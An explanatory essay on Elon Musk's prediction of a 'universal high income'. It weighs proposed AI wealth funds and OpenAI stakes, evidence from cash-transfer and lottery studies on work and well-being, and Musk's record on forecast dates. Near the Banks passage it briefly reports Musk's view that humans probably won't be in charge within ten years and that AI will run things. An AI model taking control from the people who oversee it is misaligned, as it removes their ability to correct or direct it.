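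A 5% annual dividend from the fund would come to about $1,030 a person. To pay each person $100,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $680 trillion, which is several times the value of all listed American companies. It could reach that size if AI companies grew as Musk expects, and would take 25 years if its value rose by 20% a year after paying the dividend. The bill would also take half of any new AI company that became large enough, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, so the public wouldn't own shares only in companies that had since been overtaken. But investors would be less willing to start such companies if they knew they would lose half.

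Sanders partly modeled his proposed national fund on Alaska's, which has invested some of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s. According to the bill summary, Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion, and its 2025 dividend was $1,000. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so the fund holds roughly $120,000 per resident, and the dividend was less than 1% of that. The fund earned far more, but much of what it earns now pays for the state's ordinary budget, and legislators decide each year how much is left for dividends. Congress would also be tempted to spend a national fund's earnings on the ordinary budget.

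AI companies have proposed milder versions. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and dividends for citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticizes the fund's "vague mechanisms". In private, OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a stake of 1% to 5% in the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $125 per American and pay each about $6 a year at Sanders's rate.

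Trump likes the idea of public stakes and has already taken some in Intel and IBM, but no law sets out how Americans would receive shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder because it would then protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. This is a good reason to be wary of companies offering the government small stakes, since a government with 5% of a company has a financial interest in treating it leniently but too few votes to control it.

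| Source of money | Total a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| Universal income of $100,000 (the target) | $34 trillion | $100,000 |
| Entire federal budget, 2025 | $7 trillion | $20,600 |
| New money, if output grew 12% | $2.8 trillion | $8,100 |
| 5% dividend from Sanders's fund | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Data-centre tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | $15 billion | $44 |
| 5% dividend from 5% of OpenAI | $2.1 billion | $6 |

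OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to support basic income and helped finance a large trial of it. In April 2026 he said that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", according to Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Compute is the computing power that AI runs on. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that Altman had earlier suggested giving everybody "a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, sell or donate.

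Ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment because owners' income rises automatically if AI makes the economy much richer. Company shares would be better for this than computing power. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the price of computing may keep falling as supply grows, so an allotment of computing power that covers someone's rent in 2030 might be worth very little in 2035. Shareholders also benefit from what the company earns on its next generation of chips. Weeks objects that people who live on computing credits would depend on the company that issues them, which could change the terms. A public fund holding shares in many companies would avoid most of that risk.

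Musk prefers the stock market as the way to share the gains. When asked about giving people a share, he said he had taken SpaceX public partly so that the public could own a piece of it. But people have to buy those shares, and someone who has just lost a job is more likely to sell shares than to buy them. Giving everyone free shares would solve this only for a while if people could sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash immediately, and a few buyers ended up with much of Russian industry.

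### Lower prices without payments

Falling prices would not be enough on their own, because they can't give an income to someone who has none. They do make savings go further, though. If prices fell by 90%, $50,000 in the bank would buy what $500,000 buys now, and a saver in middle age might be able to retire.

The typical American family had about $8,000 in bank accounts in 2022. If prices fell 90%, that would buy what $80,000 buys today, perhaps enough for a year of ordinary expenses. People with debts would do worse. A couple with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000, while their house and wages might have lost most of their dollar value.

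Altman expects something like this too. According to Fortune (2026), he has spoken of a "forever deflationary world" in which measured GDP might fall even as people got more for their money. Falling prices would lower the dollar figures in any plan. If prices halved, a standard of living that costs $100,000 today would cost $50,000. But the country would still have to produce 4.4 times as much as it does now to give everyone that standard of living with a quarter of its output.

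### Why the owners might not share

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist as optimistic about AI as Musk, replied to him in July that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Khosla's earlier warning that AI "could create a world where a small elite thrives" while everyone else struggles. Khosla favours a basic income but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one.

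Workers have usually won higher pay and public benefits partly because others needed them. A railway strike can stop a country, but if robots drove the trains, strikers would lose their pay while the trains kept running. Governments would also depend less on ordinary people to pay taxes on their wages and serve as soldiers. Marinescu fears that the people who profit from AI will later ask, "Well, why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

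Countries with a lot of oil show how differently this can turn out. In both Norway and Equatorial Guinea, oil brought in enormous sums with little local labour. Norway put the money in a fund that belongs to all its citizens. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich and most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969.

People without jobs can't strike, but they may still be able to vote. Retired Americans have no work to withhold, yet politicians of both parties are afraid to cut Social Security, the public pension. This is the best reason to think a democracy could keep paying everyone a high income once it had started. But retired people feel they earned their pensions by working, and younger people expect to receive one later. People who had never had a job would need others to accept that they deserved an income anyway.

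It would therefore be safer to settle who owns what before workers lose their bargaining power. Marinescu says nobody knows yet who will win or lose from AI. An insurance scheme is easiest to agree on at this stage, because most people can imagine needing it. A law that gave the public a growing share of AI companies from now on would matter enormously if Musk is right about the technology, and would cost today's owners little if he is wrong.

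Musk's politics make it harder to know what he would support. On 23 August 2026 he wrote on X, "They faced the same issues in Ancient Rome", above a post about free grain. In that post, another user wrote that the number of Romans receiving grain grew from 40,000 in 73 BC to 320,000 in 46 BC, and concluded, "Distribute a benefit and you distribute dependency." Novak (2026), writing for Gizmodo, finds this impossible to reconcile with a promise that everyone will live well without working.

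Musk could reconcile them by saying that robots would provide a high income at nobody's expense, whereas Rome paid for its grain with taxes and conquest, so other people had to work or suffer to provide it. This would remove the burden on other people, but the post he endorsed was mainly about dependency, and a universal high income would make far more people dependent than Rome ever did. According to the post, a benefit also gives power to whoever distributes it. That danger applies at least as much to a Treasury that pays everyone's living expenses, or to a company that owns most of the robots.

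The post was also too gloomy about Rome when it claimed that free grain had made later reform politically impossible. Julius Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000, and the Roman state went on handing out food for centuries.

### Whether money would stop mattering

Musk's boldest answer is that all these questions will become irrelevant. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told The Economist. He argued that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and won't need it once robots provide more of these than anyone could consume. He accepted that people would need money until then. According to Lichtenberg, Musk has also called money a database for allocating labour, which would have no purpose if nobody needed to work.

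Money helps to allocate labour, and robots might one day make that unnecessary, but prices also decide who gets things that are in short supply. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when someone on X asked how everybody could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". Robots could build many towers, but the edge of Central Park in New York is just under 10 kilometres long. If each tower took up 30 metres of it, only about 320 of the more than 130 million households in the United States could live on a top floor overlooking the park.

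Some things besides land would stay scarce however much AI and robots produced. A popular singer can give only so many concerts, and a grandmother can't be with all her grandchildren at once. If some people prefer a human therapist, the best ones will have more requests than they have time for. Other things are valuable mainly because most people don't have them, such as a seat on the first flight to Mars, the original of a famous painting, or a better house than the neighbours have.

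The investor Michael Saylor, who has a stake in the future of money because his company owns a vast amount of bitcoin, also doubts Musk's claim. Fore (2026) reports his point that technology has already made the luxuries of kings commonplace. Ordinary Americans have fresh fruit in winter and music at any hour, but they still want money. Semafor similarly argues that people will "invent new things to value", and gives the example of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for which collectors briefly paid millions. These arguments show that money would probably survive, but not that it would matter as much as it does now. Losing an auction for a painting would do little harm to someone who had good food, a comfortable home and excellent medical care for free.

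Without money, people would have to share out scarce things in some other way, such as queuing, drawing lots or letting an official decide. None of these methods takes account of how much each person wants the thing, so people would start to trade. Musk says the best picture of the future he has read is in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people have no money and live in plenty under the care of superintelligent machines. Yet in one of the novels, *Look to Windward*, so many people want seats at a famous composer's concert that they begin swapping favours for them and practically reinvent money.

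At the Abundance Summit, Musk suggested what might replace money, saying that AI would care only about energy and mass, or "power and tonnage" in LongPort's translation. He presumably means that once machines do all the work, the real limits on what they can make will be their supply of electricity and the amount of material they can move.

That is a sensible way to measure the cost of a robot-made car. But it implies that energy and materials would still be limited, and if people could spend and save units of energy, those units would be money. The United States generates about 13,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person each year. A private jet flying from New York to London burns fuel containing more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours, or about eight years of one person's equal share. If the country had ten times as much energy, everybody could take roughly one such flight a year, with little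 left over for the castle. People who preferred the castle would want to trade with people who preferred the flight.

Alternatively, the machines could decide. Musk told The Economist that humans probably won't be in charge in ten years, and that he hopes AI will care about people and want them to be happy. Minton Beddoes said she did not find the world of Banks's novels very appealing, because people in it have so little control over their lives compared with the machines. Musk replied that people there do have some control "in their small way."

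## Whether people would still work, and how they would fare

If the government paid everyone enough to live well, some people would quit their jobs immediately, while others would stay because they enjoyed their coworkers, found the work interesting or wanted extra money. No country has offered everyone that choice, but economists have studied many people who suddenly received money they didn't have to work for. Most of them kept working, though somewhat less than before.

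### Cash payments and lottery prizes

In November 2020, two American charities began paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The research organisation OpenResearch ran the study, a basic-income trial that Sam Altman helped to finance. A randomly assigned control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. All the participants lived in Texas or Illinois, were 21 to 40 years old and had low or modest incomes. Their household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

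*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) finds, in its latest estimates, that guaranteed income payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points. In the control group, 63% had a job. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30 hours, and their partners reduced their hours by about the same amount. For every extra dollar recipients were given, their household earned about 28 cents less.

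Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time looking after children, exercising or improving their skills, and those with jobs did not find better ones. They became more interested in starting a business, but Vivalt and colleagues found no clear increase in the number who did. These results give little support to the hope that free time will produce many more carers, students and inventors. They are less of a problem for Musk, who only predicts that people will be able to do as they like.

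Lottery winners keep their money, so they are a better guide to the effects of a permanent income. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow about 90,000 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000. It compared them with people who had similar earnings beforehand but won in later years. For every $100 won, a household's earnings fell by about $2.30 a year.

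That reduction is large relative to the yearly income the winnings provide. A winner in their forties who spreads $100 over the rest of their life can spend roughly $4 a year, including interest. American winners earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of yearly income. The quarter with the highest incomes earned $3.10 less a year for each $100 won, compared with $1.30 less for the quarter with the lowest.

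Swedish lottery winners reacted less strongly. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, studied about 200,000 lottery players and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings immediately fell by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours and made people about 2 percentage points less likely to work at all. Winners' spouses also cut back, but only about half as much as the winners.

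These studies lead to very different predictions if we extend them to a universal high income. Let *m* be the amount by which earnings fall for each extra dollar of yearly income. If *m* is the same for payments of any size, a household that earns *E* stops working once the payment reaches *E*/*m*. The table applies this to a couple who together earn $80,000 and start to receive $100,000 each.

| Whose behaviour the couple follow | Fall in earnings per extra dollar | What they would still earn |
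|---|---|---|
| American lottery winners | 50 cents | nothing |
| Recipients in the OpenResearch trial | 28 cents | $24,000 |
| Swedish lottery winners | 8 cents | about $63,000 |

The Swedish figure covers only the winner's own earnings after tax, so the gap between the countries is smaller than it appears in the table. But Golosov and colleagues found that European winners reacted less even on comparable measures, and they warn against using one country's results to predict another's. The couple would give up their jobs or keep most of their working hours, depending on which study we extrapolate from.

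### Why a permanent income for everyone could be different

Hardly anyone in these studies could afford never to work again. The trial paid $12,000 a year, and only about a tenth of the American winners gained more than $200,000 after tax. An older survey of Massachusetts lottery players by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) comes closer to Musk's scenario. The typical winner in their main sample won about $750,000, paid in yearly instalments, and earned about 11 cents less from work for each dollar of prize income. Golosov and colleagues think 11 cents is too low because of how the survey measured prizes and earnings.

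The trial's recipients also knew that the money would stop. Someone who quit for three years would have to explain the gap to an employer, and recipients did look harder for jobs in the final year. A permanent payment would remove that worry, so more people might quit. But the trial could also overstate how much people would cut back on work, because a temporary payment is a good opportunity to take a break or finish a course they would otherwise put off.

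Giving everyone enough money to quit would also affect work differently from giving it to one person. When one nurse wins the lottery and quits, the hospital hires another at the same wage. If every nurse could afford to quit, the hospital would have to offer much better pay or shorter shifts, which would persuade some to stay. But leisure would also be more fun if people's friends were all free on weekdays, as few are now, and nobody would need to explain why they had no job.

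Alaska's permanent oil dividend goes to nearly every resident. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that it had not reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent the money locally, creating jobs that made up for any people who stopped working. But the dividend is far too small to live on.

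The biggest difference is that lottery winners could still earn normal wages. If robots pushed most wages down to $3 an hour, few people with $100,000 a year would take a job for the money. Apart from jobs that customers want a human to do, paid work would mainly attract people who enjoyed it. So if Musk is right about the machines, the studies probably overstate how much people would work for pay, though they may still be a fair guide to what people would do with the money.

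### Marienthal and what jobs provide besides pay

Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on a single textile mill, which closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues began studying the village in late 1931, about three quarters of its 478 families had no member with a job.

The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Between 1929 and 1931 the number of books they borrowed from the library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Researchers who timed people on the main street found that the men walked slowly and kept stopping. When the researchers asked men to write down how they had spent the day, many could remember little besides getting up, eating and going to bed. Women walked faster, since they still had children and homes to look after, but many missed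 the mill too.

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). People take jobs for the pay, but a job also gives them five things they may not notice until they lose it: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a purpose they share with others, status, and regular activity. A bus driver, for example, has to get up at five, talks to colleagues at the depot, gets people to work, has an answer when a stranger asks what they do, and keeps busy until the shift ends.

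A choir or a sports club can provide some of this. Jahoda thought that no institution other than employment provided all of it to so many people, partly because the need for money makes people turn up even when they don't feel like it. This is a serious problem for optional work, because a person who can skip a shift without losing needed pay may skip one, and eventually most of them, even if they would have been happier going.

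But the people of Marienthal were also poor, and many had used up their unemployment benefit. The researchers found that morale followed income closely. Families they described as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while those they called apathetic had 19. The rules also penalized activity, since people could lose their benefit for earning any money. One man lost his after he played the harmonica for money.

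The psychologist David Fryer has argued, against Jahoda, that unemployment harms people mainly by making them poor and insecure, so that they can't plan or carry out what they want to do. On that view, a generous income would prevent most of the harm. The evidence from Marienthal doesn't show who is right, because people there lost their work, wages and prospects at the same time.

### Well-being without a job

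Later researchers have tried to separate these losses. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the loss of income could explain. Money alone would therefore not have made up for it. This does not show that the men missed working, however, because they may have felt ashamed or worried that they would never find another job.

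Shame seems to be a large part of why unemployed people are unhappy. Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement are an even better test, because their days stayed much the same but they now counted as pensioners and no longer had to look for a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb report in *Changing Identity* (2014) that they became clearly more satisfied with their lives, while people who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied as before.

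How people fare without work also depends on whether they chose to stop. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein found in *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (2012) that Germans who retired voluntarily were less happy with their income but happier with their free time, so their overall satisfaction changed little. Those forced to retire became less satisfied overall. Even voluntary retirees are an imperfect guide to Musk's future, because they can look back on a career and most people their age have also stopped working. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have no career to look back on, and at first most people their age would still be working.

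| Group | Income | Stigma | Typical change in satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | falls | yes | large fall |
| Unemployed people who reach retirement | about the same | ends | rise |
| People who choose to retire from a job | falls | no | little change |
| People forced to retire | falls | little | fall |

The comparison suggests that not working harms people much less than being expected to work when they don't have a job. If nobody needed a job, there would be less reason to look down on people without one.

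How people would fare also depends on what we mean by well-being. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole but felt about as good over the day. They enjoyed similar activities less than people with jobs did, but they could spend the working hours on something more pleasant than work. Someone without a job might therefore have pleasant days and still feel that their life was not going well.

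The strongest evidence for Jahoda's view comes from an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had no work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some of them a simple paid job for two months and gave others about the same amount of money without requiring work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) reports that the job improved people's mental health considerably more than the money alone, and that about two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. These results are hard to explain by income or by the shame of unemployment, since unemployment was normal in the camp. But a refugee camp offers very little else to do, while a rich person with free time could travel, study or join a club.

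People may not need much work to get its mental health benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied more than 70,000 people in Britain for *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019) and found that mental health improved when people without jobs started working up to eight hours a week. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. If robots left only a fifth of today's work for people, giving everyone a one-day week might be better than giving a fifth of people full-time jobs.

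More money does not reliably make people happier. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were happier than the control group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Vivalt and colleagues note that winners in another lottery study remained more satisfied with their lives, perhaps because people get used to a monthly payment more easily than to lasting wealth. But most lottery winners kept their jobs, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how people would feel without one.

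### Keynes on leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in rich countries would live four to eight times as well and might work only 15 hours a week. He thought their "permanent problem" would then be how to use their freedom. The rich of his own day already had that freedom, and he thought most of them had used it badly. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", although he believed people would eventually learn to live well.

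Keynes was about right on income. British output per person has grown more than fourfold since he made his prediction in 1930, and American output has grown faster. But full-time workers in both countries still work well over 35 hours a week. *The Future of Leisure* (Spence, 2026) reports that working hours in rich countries have halved since the 1870s, so people took some of the gains as free time, but much less than Keynes expected.

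One reason people keep working is that they keep finding new things to buy. Keynes admitted that the desire to feel superior to others might have no limit. Under universal high income, some people might keep working to satisfy that desire, if they could still find jobs that paid enough to make a difference.

Spence argues that free time becomes real leisure only when something gives it structure, income and status. Otherwise, online platforms tend to fill it. Musk's plan would provide the income, but a cheque from the Treasury can't supply structure or status, which are both on Jahoda's list.

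### Whether to welcome the end of work

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should want machines to take their jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and is getting worse. Employers have great power over their staff, many jobs are insecure, and work takes over the rest of life as people train for it, travel to it and recover from it. Workers may say they like their jobs, but they have had to build their lives around them and have seen few alternatives.

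This usefully corrects Jahoda, whose five benefits of work fit decent jobs better than bad ones. A warehouse worker on unpredictable night shifts gets little structure or company from the job. If the worker's income were secure, losing the job could be a relief.

Danaher is less optimistic about what machines might do outside the workplace. If AI also made the scientific discoveries and solved the social problems, people could lose the chance to achieve anything important. He suggests they could still live well by playing games, in the broad sense used by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People can become skilled, make friends and show courage in a game even though nothing outside it depends on the result.

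Musk's vegetable garden is a game in this sense, since the gardener could go to the store. He has also compared future work to sports and video games, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Chess suggests that people could enjoy this kind of work even if machines did it better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a phone could now beat any human player, yet millions of people still play, study and watch the game.

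Games can't easily give people the feeling that somebody needs them. Patients go without care when a nurse stays home, whereas a chess player's absence disappoints an opponent. If a robot could take over immediately and do better, the nurse would be needed less, and nursing would become more like playing chess in that respect. Many people would find that a loss even if they were rich. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026), Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas, describes feeling dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job.

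In *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, published in the Irish Times in August, the psychologist Ian Robertson (2026) responds to Musk's claim that within ten years machines will do every mental and physical job much better than any human. He answers that humans have three things that Musk's machines will never have. Having them may comfort people who fear that a better machine would make them worthless, but it wouldn't fill their days or bring them into contact with other people, as Jahoda thought a job does.

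RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) agrees with Danaher that the end of compulsory work could be a liberation, but warns that people could end up adrift if society waits until the last minute to prepare. This seems right, because schools prepare children largely for jobs, and adults arrange their friendships and routines around them. Developing a new way of life would take longer than starting government payments, which can begin within months.

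Musk himself has had doubts from the beginning. He told Rishi Sunak in 2023 that finding meaning would be a challenge in a world where AI could do everything. In Paris the following year, he asked whether people's lives would have meaning if computers and robots could do everything better than humans. He suggested that people might still have a role in giving AI its meaning, but did not explain how they would spend their time.

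When Musk warned in January 2026 that "your job won't matter", he could have meant that people will be able to live well without their jobs, which is the freedom he promises, or that nobody would notice if they stopped doing them. Musk has had enough money to retire for more than 20 years, but his companies' employees and customers depend on his decisions, so his job still matters in the second sense. His example shows that people may work very hard when they don't need the money, but not that they would do so if a machine could run the company better.

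Volunteer firefighters, who make up well over half of all firefighters in the United States, are a more ordinary example. They get everything on Jahoda's list without a full-time wage: regular training, a crew, a common purpose, respect in the town and plenty to do. People with a high income and no job could do much more volunteer work. But these volunteers turn out at three in the morning because a house will burn down if they don't. If robots could put out the fire faster, the town would have to decide whether to let people do it anyway, and few families would want to wait for a slower human crew.

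## When it might happen, and Musk's record of dates

When work might become optional matters to anyone deciding whether to train for a new career or save for old age. Musk gave no date at first, telling Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that "it's hard to say exactly what that moment is" (Fortune, 2023). Since late 2025 he has offered dates, most recently a range ending in 2036.

### Musk's dates since 2023

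At the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, Musk said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). Less than two weeks later, he told the podcast People by WTF that work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15 (Coacci, 2025, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*). In January 2026, he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years.

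He then gave earlier dates. In July he told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036. In December, when asked about wealth taxes on Tim Pool's podcast, he said robots and superintelligence would make them irrelevant and predicted a "universal epic income" in five to ten years. Perfil's *Elon Musk proyecta un “ingreso épico universal” en reemplazo del salario* (2026) takes that remark from the Russian broadcaster RT.

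| When | What Musk predicted | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nobody will need a job | none |
| May 2024 | Any job will be optional in the long term | none |
| November 2025 (forum) | Work will be optional in 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
| November 2025 (podcast) | The same in under 20 years, perhaps 10 or 15 | 2035 to 2045 |
| January 2026 | Retirement savings won't matter in 10 or 20 years | 2036 to 2046 |
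| July 2026 | Money won't matter | 2036 |
| December 2026 | Everyone will have an "epic" income in 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |

Money ceasing to matter would be a bigger change than work becoming optional. But a person who doesn't need money doesn't need wages, so the July remark implies that work will be optional by 2036. Since November 2025, the end of Musk's predicted range has moved about nine years earlier and the start about four.

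Fore writes that Musk has kept pushing back the timeline for his age of abundance. That is true of his dates for the technology, but not of his dates for optional work. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In January 2026 he said 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and in July he told The Economist "roughly five years", or about 2031. Large-scale production of Optimus has also slipped by about a year.

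Musk's schedule is therefore much tighter. In November 2025 he expected mass production of Optimus to begin at the end of 2026 and gave 2045, 19 years later, as the latest date for optional work. He now expects large-scale production at the end of 2027 and abundance by 2036, which leaves about nine years to build the robots, put them to work and get the proceeds to everyone.

### Self-driving cars and other promises

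Self-driving cars are the best test of how reliable Musk's dates are. He has made specific promises about them for more than ten years, and the cars, like Optimus, need AI that can control a machine around people.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete autonomy" in about two years (December 2015) | end of 2017 | Tesla gave its first public rides with no employee in the car in January 2026 |
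| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York (October 2016) | end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date. A customer's car drove from Los Angeles to South Carolina in late 2025 with the driver supervising |
| More than a million robotaxis on the road (April 2019) | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| Robotaxis for about half of the US population (July 2025) | end of 2025 | Tesla's public rides still had an employee in every car |
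| A robotaxi without a steering wheel for under $30,000 (October 2024) | before 2027 | Tesla opened invitation-only orders at $29,990 in November 2026 |
| 500,000 cars a year (May 2016) | 2018 | Tesla made about 510,000 in 2020 |
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket (April 2011) | 2013 | It flew in February 2018 |
| Two cargo ships on Mars (September 2017) | 2022 | The Starship rocket made its first full test flight in April 2023 |

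By December 2026 Tesla's robotaxis were operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million miles without a driver, according to company figures in Sina's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla reports no injuries between 22 January and 18 October. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June. Even if Tesla's service covered every town in both states, it would reach about 16% of Americans, a year after Musk expected it to reach half.

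Musk delivered the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, nearly on time, but the AI that would make it useful to an ordinary buyer still isn't complete. He told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Tesla staff still have to move stuck vehicles remotely, and that the company hasn't finished the software that would let owners do this themselves.

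One way to use this record is to compare how long Musk allowed with how long the work took. He allowed two years for autonomy, and Tesla needed about ten just to start a small service, so it took five times as long. The Falcon Heavy took about 2.5 times as long as he had allowed, counting to the end of 2013, and the 500,000 cars took about 1.7 times as long. If his latest forecast of five to ten years were late by the same factors, the epic income would arrive:

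- between 2035 and 2043, if it went like the car factory;
- between 2039 and 2051, if it went like the rocket;
- between 2051 and 2076, if it went like self-driving.

These dates are too rough to base life plans on, and they make Musk's record look better than it is because they use only promises that eventually came true. The self-driving comparison is probably the closest, since a robot that cooks and cleans also has to deal with unfamiliar places. However, today's AI is much better than anything Tesla had in 2015, so robots may not take as long to develop.

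### Late or wrong

Lichtenberg quotes a user on X who wrote in July that Musk "is often right in the end, but usually about 10–15 years early". That describes his engineering forecasts fairly well, though the promises in the table that he has kept came two to eight years late. People who said in 2019 that Tesla would never run a car without a driver were wrong too.

Some of his other forecasts were wrong. In March 2020 he wrote that the United States would probably have close to zero new Covid cases by the end of April. At the end of April the country was recording more than 20,000 a day. In October 2024 he said the government could cut at least $2 trillion from its budget. DOGE, the office he later ran, claimed savings of about a tenth of that, and total federal spending rose. The first result depended on how millions of people behaved and the second on Congress, and Musk couldn't change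 either by making his engineers work harder. Two examples don't prove a pattern, but they are a reason to trust him less on who will receive the gains from AI than on whether somebody can build the machines.

It is fairer to call a missed date a delay only if the technology has made measurable progress, because otherwise no evidence could count against Musk. Tesla's self-driving is late by this test, since the company went from needing an attentive driver to operating cars with nobody in them. For universal high income there is little to measure so far, because the United States has no permanent national payment that would let working-age people live well without a job.

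A forecast that comes true late can still be wrong for someone who relied on it. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves. Some customers paid thousands of dollars in advance for the software. In January 2025 Musk admitted that even cars with a later computer would need an upgrade. A customer who had paid for the software and sold the car in 2022 never got a car that could drive itself, regardless of what happened in Austin afterwards.

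Musk's advice on retirement carries a similar risk. A 57-year-old who saves $6,000 a year at 5% interest for ten years and retires in 2036 would have about $75,000. If Musk is right, the saver will have cut back on spending unnecessarily. If his prediction comes true ten years late, someone who took his advice and didn't save will have about $75,000 less at 67, when finding a job may be hard.

### What Musk stands to gain

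In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that would give Musk about 12% of the company in 12 parts. For each part, Tesla must reach both a higher market value and a business goal. Besides profit targets, the goals include 20 million cars, a million robots, a million robotaxis and 10 million subscriptions to its driving software. He has ten years to meet them. Tesla now has 1.7 million paying users of that software, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

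The package therefore gives Musk until 2035 to put a million robotaxis into service, which he once promised for 2020. Its target for Tesla's robots is also a million, a thousandth of the billion humanoids he predicts the world will have within ten years. A pay target isn't a forecast, but this one means the robot business could fall far short of his prediction and still help make him richer.

He also has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which develops AI that could direct robots. SpaceX was worth about $1.6 trillion in July, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Perfil reports that Tesla and SpaceX called off their merger talks on 7 December and that Tesla's shares fell about 11%.

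Investors pay today for profits they expect years from now, so Musk gains as soon as people believe his forecast. If it turns out to be wrong in 2036, he will still have had ten years of easier fundraising and a higher share price. This is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't own the companies. His financial stake doesn't refute the forecast, because he would have the same stake if everything he said were true. Someone who runs a robot company also knows things that outsiders don't, and investment can help a forecast come true by paying for the factories.

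Musk says he cares more about control than money. He told The Economist that his fortune gives him the power to direct his companies for a while, until AI is in charge. He had called for a slowdown in AI in 2023, but he said he couldn't see any way to stop it, so his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side. The magazine remarked that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests". His confidence also comes partly from an attitude he decided to adopt, which is little evidence of what 2036 will be like. He added that a pandemic or a world war could derail the forecast.

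### Other people's forecasts

Several forecasters who, unlike Musk, don't have robot companies also expect AI to be extremely capable within a few years. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

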